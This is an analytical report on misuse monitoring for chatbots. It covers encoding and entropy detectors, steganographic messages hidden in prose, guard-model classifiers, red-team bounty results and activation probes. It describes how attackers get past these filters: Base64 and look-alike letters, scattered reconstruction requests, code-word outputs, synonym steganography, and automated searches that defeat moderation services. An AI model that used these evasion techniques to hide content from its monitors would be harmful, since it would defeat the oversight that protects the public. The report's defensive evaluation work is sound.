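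The results for individual encodings give a closer estimate of the false-positive rate. For four of the five encodings, the filter was 99.6% accurate in telling encoded prompts from plain ones. The identical scores suggest that it made the same errors each time, by wrongly flagging the same plain prompts. In a set that is half plain, a 0.4% error rate would then mean a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. On the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, the filter would flag about 80,000 plain-text conversations as encoded. Many of the correct flags would also concern harmless users, since the filter detects encoding, not misuse.

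The method failed on Chinese and Arabic. A Chinese word often has only one or two characters, so even a tokeniser that handles Chinese well produces few characters per token. For both languages, the number of characters per token overlapped with that of encoded English, so a threshold that catches encoded text would also flag people writing ordinary Chinese or Arabic.

The researchers' fix uses a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, which learned its merges almost entirely from English and often has to split a single Chinese character across several tokens. A token that holds only part of a character decodes to a placeholder. A three-character Chinese greeting becomes six tokens, which decode separately to at least six characters. The filter adds up the lengths of the decoded pieces and divides by the length of the original text. English gives a ratio of 1 whether or not it is enciphered, while Chinese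 and Arabic give more than 1, so the filter can restrict its threshold to text with a ratio of 1.

This stops the false flags by exempting the text from the check, so the filter does not look for encoded Chinese or Arabic. The researchers left these attacks out because they had seen no solid evidence that they work. They also tested only English, Chinese and Arabic, which leaves out Russian, Hindi, Japanese and nearly every low-resource language. Swahili might be a particular problem. It uses plain Latin letters, so the second tokeniser would not exempt it, but a tokeniser trained on little Swahili may split its words into short pieces and push the count below the threshold.

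Encoded text can also make up a small part of a longer message. To find it, *Broken-Token* moves a five-token window along the text and applies the threshold at each position. The paper shows that the filter can recognise encodings as short as about three tokens, but gives no false-positive rate for the windowed version. That rate is likely to be higher than without the window, as it was for perplexity filters.

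### Entropy and compressed data

Another way to notice encoded data is to measure its entropy, which describes how evenly a text uses its characters. If character *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the text, the entropy in bits per character is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A text that repeats one letter has an entropy of 0 bits per character. English prose has a little over 4, because some letters are much more common than others. Random data encoded in Base64 uses 64 characters equally often and approaches 6, and raw random bytes approach 8.

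Character entropy misses some encoded text. Random data in hexadecimal uses only 16 characters, so its entropy is at most 4 bits per character, about the same as English. A cipher that shifts every letter changes which letters are common but not how uneven their frequencies are, so the entropy stays the same. Short encoded strings are also hard to detect because a string of 32 characters can't have a measured entropy above 5 bits per character.

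Compressing the text is a similar test that also accounts for repeated words and phrases. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that in 200 samples, gzip, a standard compression program, reduced human writing to 54% of its original size on average and AI-generated writing to 59%. Random bytes do not shrink. Random data in Base64 shrinks to about 75%, because each 8-bit character carries only 6 bits of data. A long stretch of a chatbot's response that barely compresses is therefore unlikely to be ordinary prose.

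Compressed data looks random because compression removes patterns. If the output still had an obvious pattern, a better program could have made it smaller. Encrypted data also looks random, since a good cipher leaves no pattern that someone without the key could use. A detector that measures randomness can flag both kinds of data but can't determine what they mean. Photographs, software packages, password hashes and access keys all produce similar results. Source code that a program has shortened to save space can also trigger the detector.

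A monitor can recover the contents of compressed data without the key it would need for encrypted data. A gzip file, for example, starts with fixed identifying bytes, so the monitor can recognise the format, decompress the file and check the contents.

A guard model can't replace the decompression program. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models partly on gzip data. The models could not continue a compressed sequence coherently and apparently never learned how the compression worked. A chatbot would probably also struggle to write compressed text one token at a time. An agent that can run code is the more realistic concern, since it can call a compression program and return the result.

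No published studies seem to measure how well monitors detect compressed text in a model's output. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* lists gzip inside Base64 among its untested combinations. The case for entropy and compression checks therefore rests on how they work, and their false-positive rates on real chatbot traffic are unknown.

When a monitor can't read a piece of data, it can still pass the decision to a person or another system. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security system for AI agents, rates how heavily a command is disguised, and if the rating is medium or high, the agent must get the user's approval before running it. Asking the user suits this setting, where an outsider has planted the instructions and the user is the victim. In misuse monitoring the user is the suspect, so the decision has to go to the company's own reviewers or to a more capable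 detector.

### Messages hidden in ordinary prose

Some disguises leave nothing odd for these tests to find. Two parties can hide a message in a normal-looking answer by agreeing that certain word choices stand for ones and zeros. In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) took 104 responses from two small models and hid a message in each by three methods: adding invisible characters, controlling which tokens the model picked, and swapping words for synonyms.

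Deleting invisible characters destroyed every message of the first kind. For the other two kinds, the defence rewrote a response only if a detector flagged it. At a threshold set for a false-positive rate of about 1%, the detector flagged 51 of the 104 messages carried by token choices but only one of the 104 carried by synonyms. The detector was the weak point, since rewriting every response would have destroyed 103 of the synonym messages. A looser threshold stopped 72 of the synonym messages but also made the system rewrite 35 of the 104 clean responses.

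The synonym method is slow, however. Each response carried between one and four bits, so a page of 2,000 characters at eight bits each would need at least 4,000 responses. The method could leak a password over time, but it's a poor way to obtain long technical instructions.

A prompt can also give ordinary words private meanings, so the response may look harmless when read without the prompt. No decoder or statistical test can recover those meanings from the response alone. This is one reason companies use exchange classifiers, which judge a response together with its prompt.

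### What disguise costs the attacker

Even when a model can undo a disguise, it often does worse work when it has to read or write in an unusual form. Maddula put 300 harmful requests to five small open models, with three to nine billion parameters, in plain text and in six altered forms. Another language model then labelled the responses. Five of the seven forms gave these results:

| Form of the request | Model misunderstood it | Model gave harmful help |
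|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.3% | 22.9% |
| Invisible characters | 0.7% | 17.2% |
| Look-alike letters | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| Digits in place of letters | 36.5% | 2.4% |
| Base64 | 65.6% | 0.1% |

Some models claimed to have decoded the Base64 but then answered a different question. When asked about attacking a database, for example, Mistral 7B gave a recipe for tomato sauce. In a test that counts only harmful answers, these models would appear to have resisted the attack, when in most cases they had failed to decode the request.

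The labels may overstate how often models misunderstood the harder forms, and Mistral 7B alone produced 85% of the harmful answers. Even so, the results are a good reason for companies to deal with invisible characters and look-alike letters first. These disguises take attackers little effort, and normalisation removes them easily.

Larger models also become less accurate under attacks that involve disguise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a test of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each. The model's accuracy fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack method and 49% under another. Guessing would score 25%, so the first method removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half.

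An attacker who gets past the monitor in this way may therefore receive unreliable answers, which matters a great deal in work where one wrong step ruins the result. This protection does not extend to all jailbreaks, since OpenAI's automated attack on GPT-5.6 barely reduced the model's capability. Neither method tested on Claude Opus 4 used a disguise that depends on the prompt, so the effect of such disguises on capability is unknown. The gap between the two results also concerned the Anthropic researchers, because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that preserve more of a model's ability.

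## Classifiers that read the prompt and the response

A harmful request in fluent English, with no encoding and no stock phrases, can get past every detector described so far. Detecting it requires interpreting what the user is asking for. Companies mostly use guard models for this.

### From a written policy to a threshold

Building a guard model starts with a written policy on what counts as harmful. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one for chemical weapons that lists both permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The permitted list reduces false positives, because a classifier trained only on harmful chemistry would probably learn to flag all chemistry.

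The developer then needs examples. People can label real messages, but serious misuse is rare and labelling is slow, so Anthropic has language models write most of the examples. A model with no training in refusal generates requests across every category of the constitution, and then harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and wrapping them in known types of jailbreak, and another program generates new attacks. Anthropic also adds many harmless messages. When the policy changes, the company can edit the constitution and generate a new set.

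Fine-tuning on these examples turns a general language model into a classifier. In the simplest method, a template prompts the model for a verdict on a message, and the score is the probability the model gives to the answer "harmful". A company can instead prompt a general model without fine-tuning it, which is quicker to set up. But in Sharma and colleagues' tests, fine-tuned versions of the small Claude 3.5 Haiku blocked more jailbreaks than prompted versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while adding fewer refusals and using less computation.

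The last step is choosing a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. Some guard models offer a cruder control. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", and the company using it decides whether that counts as harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent test of 33 detectors, found that counting these texts as harmful raised Qwen3Guard's catch rate on harmful prompts from 82.3% to 94.9%.

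### Fixed categories and policies supplied at run time

Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard learn a fixed list of harm categories during training. A company whose rules differ has to retrain the model or accept the mismatch. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, takes a company's written policy as part of its input, so the company can change its rules by editing the policy. The model reasons through the policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the online-safety group ROOST, gives advice on writing the policy, including how long to make it.

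OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model applied several policies to a text at once and got credit only if every verdict was right. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it is based on and 43.2% for GPT-5. Accuracy on individual policies can be much higher than these scores. With six policies, for example, a model that was right 88% of the time on each would score about 46% if its errors were independent.

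OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. It also says that gpt-oss-safeguard, like OpenAI's internal safety reasoner, needs too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform.

The more accurate design depends on the task. Waibl and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of plain harmful requests and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught 89.0%. *SafePro* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional work, found gpt-oss-safeguard much more accurate. The researchers gave it a policy written to match the test's definition of unsafe, while Qwen3Guard relied on its built-in categories. A company that can describe its risks precisely may get the same advantage. But general models prompted as judges were much more accurate than either guard model on *SafePro*'s tasks.

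The wording of the instructions also affects accuracy, and its effect is hard to predict. Waibl and colleagues gave general models either a short request to classify the prompt as harmful or not, a longer policy, or the longer policy with a list of harm categories. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 93.9% with the short request, 86.1% with the policy and 89.8% with the list added. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% with the short request to 84.5% with either longer version. A company therefore needs to test its policy on the model that will apply it.

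### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The system Anthropic published in January 2025 had separate input and output classifiers. The output classifier scored the response at every token so that the system could stop it partway.

The output classifier had to estimate from an unfinished response whether the whole response would be harmful. Training minimised

*L* = *λL*ₙₜₚ + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ),

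where *y* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and *p*ₜ is the estimated probability of harm after *t* tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows steeply when a confident estimate is wrong. *L*ₙₜₚ is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, weighted by *λ*, and it discourages the model from fitting the labels too narrowly. During training, the researchers gradually changed *p*ₜ from the current score to the highest score so far. This matches how the system works in use, because a response that crosses the threshold stops for good.

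Anthropic's main results come from two versions of this system, with the best robustness figures from one and the best cost figures from the other. The first was a prototype tuned to block as much as possible. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described a strategy that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

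Many of the partial successes exploited the marking scheme. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response.

The second version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, it cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. The paid attackers had not tried to jailbreak this version.

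The 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. On the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, a 0.38-point increase would mean 38,000 more refusals daily. The narrow subject also helped keep refusals low. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader policy, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

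### Judging a response with its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that further testing found two weaknesses in using separate classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text and has the model put them together, so no single passage looks harmful to the input classifier. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to answer in code words or metaphors. If the model calls chemicals "food flavourings", for instance, the output classifier receives text that resembles a recipe.

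Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt alone, then checks the prompt and the growing response together every few tokens. The software stores its calculations on the earlier text so it doesn't have to repeat them. A request split into scattered pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts putting them together, and code words are easier to interpret alongside the prompt that defined them.

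Anthropic found that its existing input classifier could check a response together with its prompt without special training. This took about 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model now checked the responses. It also fixes only the weaknesses caused by checking prompts and responses separately. An attack can still work if the classifier can't interpret its disguise even with the prompt.

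### The two-stage cascade

To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per conversation, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *e* of the traffic, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *ec*₂.

Anthropic's first stage used about a third as much compute as its second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of that compute.

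The first stage can wrongly flag nearly a tenth of all conversations without disrupting users, because the second stage decides what to block. The first stage's misses are more serious than its false alarms, so Anthropic set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests.

The complete cascade used 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier. An updated second-stage classifier and engineering improvements reduced computing threefold even without a first stage, so the cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. A later version saves much more computing by using an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal states, as the first stage.

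The savings did not come with more refusals. The production refusal rate was 0.073% for Anthropic's later implementation of the two-classifier design, 0.038% for the exchange classifier and 0.036% for the cascade. At that rate, the cascade would block about 3,600 conversations a day on the hypothetical service, including any that should be blocked.

### What the red-teaming counts can show

Anthropic again paid people to attack these systems, this time with eight target questions. It counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got a system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Because the systems received different amounts of testing, it compared vulnerabilities per query.

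If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate *λ* per query, the number *k* found in *n* queries follows a Poisson distribution:

P(*k*) = e^(−*λn*) (*λn*)^*k* / *k*!

A 95% interval contains the rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The researchers do not give such intervals, but their counts imply these:

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
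|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |

Anthropic's post says that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. The measured rates did differ by that much, but their intervals overlap almost completely. If the older pair and the exchange classifier were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. For the cascade compared with the older pair, the figure is about one in nine.

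Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the queries are not independent trials. One skilled attacker may refine an idea over thousands of attempts and then submit several related successes. The tests also differed in more than their classifiers. The older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the other two systems guarded Claude Opus 4. For the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes.

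Participants' reported times also offer some support for the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, and they took an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, less time than those in the exchange classifier.

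No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that made the cascade answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks against it, with substantial effort and automated tools. For a company worried about well-resourced attackers, this finding matters more than the difference between 2 vulnerabilities and 5.

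These rates measure how often people paid to look for vulnerabilities found one, not the share of real misuse that the classifiers catch. Most of the other queries were failed or unfinished attempts, so 9 vulnerabilities per million queries does not mean that the system stops 99.999% of misuse. Once somebody shares a working strategy, others can use it repeatedly without searching. On the other hand, many real offenders put in far less effort than a person working for a $35,000 reward.

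### Independent tests of public guard models

Outside researchers can't run Anthropic's classifiers as standalone products, so independent comparisons cover detectors that anyone can download or buy. In early 2025, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn compared five specialised products with general models asked only to label each prompt harmful or benign (*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, 2025). Their test, BELLS, had 990 plain prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions of such prompts that were disguised or wrapped in jailbreaks.

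| Detector | Plain harmful prompts caught | Harmful jailbreak prompts caught | Plain harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simply asked | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| NeMo, using GPT-3.5 | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The paper's summary table appears to have the headings of its two catch-rate columns swapped. The order here agrees with its results for individual harm categories.)

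LLM Guard caught most jailbreaks but almost no plainly worded harmful requests, which suggests it mainly recognises what jailbreaks look like. According to the researchers' post, also titled *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, such products flag a jailbreak template even when it contains a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The last column leaves out harmless questions in jailbreak templates, so it makes these products look better than they are.

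Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse depends mainly on a model's general ability. They also found that models' judgements of whether a prompt was harmful often conflicted with how they responded to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered prompts it classed as harmful, or refused ones it classed as harmless, in about 30% of cases, and Mistral Large did so in over 50%. So even a second call to the same model, asking only whether the prompt is harmful, can catch requests that it would otherwise answer.

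In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (ACL 2026), Xin, Chen and colleagues reached a more favourable view of specialised filters. They took 417 harmful requests from public benchmarks and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They ran ten attack methods on seven models and tested six filters, most of which checked both prompts and responses. At least one filter could detect nearly every kind of attack. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, let through at most 9% of the prompts from any attack. Llama Guard let through between 0% and 48%, depending on the attack and the model under attack.

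Llama Guard had the best balance on plain prompts. It caught 96% of harmful prompts and flagged 6% of harmless ones, although the paper's chart of the same test implies that it flagged about 10% of harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught 77% of harmful prompts and flagged 5% of harmless ones, while o3 caught 99% and flagged 14%. Checking a conversation with o3 also took about seven seconds and cost about one cent, so checking every conversation on the hypothetical service would cost roughly $96,000 a day.

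Those catch rates are for attackers who ignore the filter. In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues changed one attack program so that it kept searching until its result also passed OpenAI's moderation service. The program's success rate against the filter rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, close to the 97.6% it achieved with no filter. The researchers emphasise the extra searching that the filter required, but the average number of search rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. A filter that an attacker can test freely and automatically may add little protection.

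*BELLS-O*, which succeeds the 2025 test, partly reverses that study's conclusion:

| Detector | Plain prompts: caught / wrongly flagged | Jailbreak prompts: caught / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 94.9% / 0.0% | not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general model | 93.5% / 0.3% | 88.2% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | 89.5% / 0.3% | 90.5% / 15.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% / 20.3% | 95.3% / 81.9% |
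| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% / 2.0% | not tested |

On plain prompts, the best specialised guard models now match the best general models and are typically about five times faster. Waibl and colleagues found that general models were better against jailbreaks, but the specialised products in that part of the test were five dedicated detectors of jailbreaks and injected instructions. That part did not include Qwen3Guard or the other content classifiers, so the result doesn't show that general models would beat them too.

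Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrongly flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% for its predecessor, but caught about the same share of jailbreaks. No usable detector reliably caught ASCII art (text drawn with keyboard characters), and the median catch rate for it was 11.6%.

### Why the tests disagree

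The results conflict partly because the researchers tested different products. Several products in the 2025 BELLS study look for jailbreaks, whereas Llama Guard, the most balanced filter in Xin and colleagues' test, classifies harmful content. BELLS also gave detectors only the prompt, while Xin and colleagues let most of theirs check the response too, giving those detectors a second chance to catch an attack.

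Llama Guard caught 96% of plain prompts in Xin and colleagues' test, but Llama Guard 4 caught only about 63% in BELLS and 70% in *BELLS-O*. Xin and colleagues may have tested a different version, and they drew on well-known benchmarks, which guard-model developers have had years to train on. Different definitions of harm probably contribute to the gap too. GPT-4 caught every BELLS prompt about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons but only 30% of the harmful requests for expert advice, perhaps because the rest fell outside its definition of harm.

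False-positive rates depend even more on the test set. The harmless prompts in BELLS include questions such as what to do about a snake bite. Those in Xin and colleagues' set include a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology, so a higher false-positive rate on that set is unsurprising. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1% of a different harmless set, compared with 2.0% in *BELLS-O*.

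The most extreme case is Meta's Prompt Guard, which flagged 0.6% of harmless prompts in both BELLS and *GuardrailAgent* but 100% in Xin and colleagues' test. Harder prompts alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Prompt Guard has separate labels for jailbreaks and for instructions injected by a third party, and many ordinary requests are phrased as instructions. A test that counts either label as a flag could therefore record almost every prompt as flagged.

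Researchers also have to decide how to label a harmless question inside a jailbreak wrapper. Waibl and colleagues label it harmless, which is why Lakera Guard's false-positive rate is 81.9%. A team reviewing accounts might still want the flag, since the user may be testing a jailbreak before using it for something harmful.

The tests can also favour particular detectors by accident. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a modified Mistral model had written many of the prompts, and a small Mistral model caught about 97% of the harmful ones. After another model paraphrased those prompts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other detector's score changed much.

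These test sets are too small to show whether a detector's false-positive rate is low enough for a large service. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 plain harmless prompts in *BELLS-O*, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%, or 130,000 false flags a day on the hypothetical service. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.05%, a test would need about 6,000 harmless prompts with no false flags.

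## Monitors built from the model's own activations and judgement

A guard model has to process a conversation that the chatbot has already processed, and it is usually less capable than the chatbot. A company can avoid some of this repeated work, and assess the conversation more accurately, by using the chatbot's own processing. It can measure the chatbot's activations while the model is answering, or ask the model afterwards whether the conversation looked harmful.

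### What the internal states contain

As a language model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Later layers use them to predict the next token, so the activations have to contain whatever information the model has extracted from the text so far. An activation probe reads these numbers.

Probes could be especially useful against disguised text. A model that helpfully answers an encoded question must have recovered at least part of its meaning, and the model's activations should contain some trace of that meaning even if an outside detector can't decipher the text. But the trace may differ from the one left by the same question in plain English, so a probe trained only on plain English may miss it.

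An early Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. The researchers trained all of them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought help with biological weapons. The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs between 2% and 9% as much computing as the monitored model. Retraining only the model's last layer as a classifier, at a cost of perhaps 4%, worked slightly better than a separate classifier that needs 25%. (These costs are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential.)

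Many of the test prompts came from people who were attacking different models and knew nothing about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do worse than outside classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

### Scoring a response as it appears

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the probe that Anthropic went on to develop. It is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, the raw score and the estimated probability of harm are

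*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = *σ*(*z*ₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ)).

Training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. A raw score of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores mean harm is more likely.

Single tokens give unreliable scores. A chemical name in a harmless answer might produce a brief spike, and since the system scores every token, one spike could stop the whole response. During training, the probe therefore uses the average of the last 16 raw scores:

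*z̄*ₜ = (1/16) (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅).

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2. Alone, that token would imply a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average of all 16 is about −1.4, which implies 20%. Sixteen tokens that each score 2 give 88%, so the probe responds more to sustained evidence than to an isolated spike. In use, Anthropic replaces the 16-token window with a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the software then stores only one number between tokens.

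Another difficulty is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one then turns to weapons. The shared paragraph is labelled "harmful" in one conversation and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training, which penalises the probe at every token, would push the paragraph's score towards 50%.

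Anthropic's loss function gives most weight to the places where the probe already sees the strongest signs of harm:

*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ BCE(*y*, *σ*(*z̄*ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*).

Here *y* is the label, BCE is the same penalty for wrong estimates that Anthropic used for its first classifiers, and *τ*, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If the averaged scores at three points are −3, −3 and 3, the third point gets 99.5% of the weight. When a conversation starts harmlessly and later becomes harmful, the probe can therefore give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, a high score anywhere gets most of the weight and a heavy penalty. This weighting suits a filter that stops a response the first time the score crosses the threshold.

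Anthropic tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The averaging and the weighted loss each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both worked best. Reading every layer of the model also helped. With all three, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, close to the rate for a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The researchers set both detectors to refuse 0.1% of a public set of chatbot conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

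The probe needs far less computation than the separate classifier. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe does about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Anthropic's production system

The production version of Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic described in January 2026, uses the probe as the first stage of a cascade. The probe scores every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, a separate exchange classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also judges the conversation. The system then combines the two raw scores:

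*z*_final = 0.55 *z*_probe + 0.45 *z*_classifier.

If the probe's score is 1, which is mildly suspicious, and the classifier's is −3, which strongly indicates no harm, the combined score is −0.8, or a 31% probability of harm. The combination works well because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes. On Anthropic's collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's and classifier's rankings agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

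Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A shadow deployment normally scores real conversations without interfering in them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. At these rates, the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day would send about 550,000 to the second stage and refuse 5,000.

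People also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, but nobody found a strategy that got all eight target questions answered with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The paper compares the system with its three predecessors:

| System | Computing, relative to the oldest | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production refusal rate |
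|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The production system's clearest improvement is that it uses about an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade and about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. The probe adds almost no compute, so nearly all of the system's compute goes to running the second stage on 5.5% of traffic.

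The evidence that the production system protects better is much weaker. With one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the measured rates of all three older systems. If the production system were as vulnerable as the cascade without a probe, a result at least this good would occur about half the time. The one successful attack took 30 hours to find, which the paper notes is the longest minimum discovery time of any system, but a minimum taken from one attack tends to be longer than a minimum taken from 5 or 13.

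Refusals did not fall with every redesign, since the production system interrupted more conversations than either the exchange classifier or the cascade without a probe. The cascade's rate was 0.036% and the production system's was 0.050%, a difference of about 1,400 conversations a day on the hypothetical service. The probe's tendency to flag harmless science may explain part of this difference, although the systems also had different thresholds and guarded different models.

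The new refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% for the later version of Anthropic's two-classifier design. The paper compares it instead with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for the first version in 2025, which gives a drop of about seven-eighths. Those two figures come from different set-ups, because the 0.38 was an increase in percentage points for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons.

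### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google has also put probes into the public version of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which covered requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes in the study read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classified only the user's input. These requests are hard to detect because attackers and defenders often ask nearly the same thing about the same flaw.

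The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on long ones, typically more than 900,000 tokens each. They built the long prompts by surrounding a request with related computer code. The simplest design, a linear probe that averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 99% of the attacks.

Averaging explains the failure. If a harmful request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, it makes up only 1/9,000 of the average. Even if each of those tokens scored 50 points higher than the rest, the average would rise by less than 0.01. An attention probe, which learns to give important tokens more weight, did little better and missed 88%. It gives each harmless token a small weight, but there are very many of them. If each had a thousandth of the weight of a harmful token, together they would still outweigh the request by nine to one.

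A probe can instead use the highest score anywhere in the text, so that harmless text cannot dilute the signal. This creates the same problem as with windowed perplexity filters, since a long harmless prompt offers hundreds of thousands of chances for a false alarm. As a compromise, the design that the researchers selected for further tests computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

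| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed | Attacks told as stories missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 1.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 1.0% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.3% |
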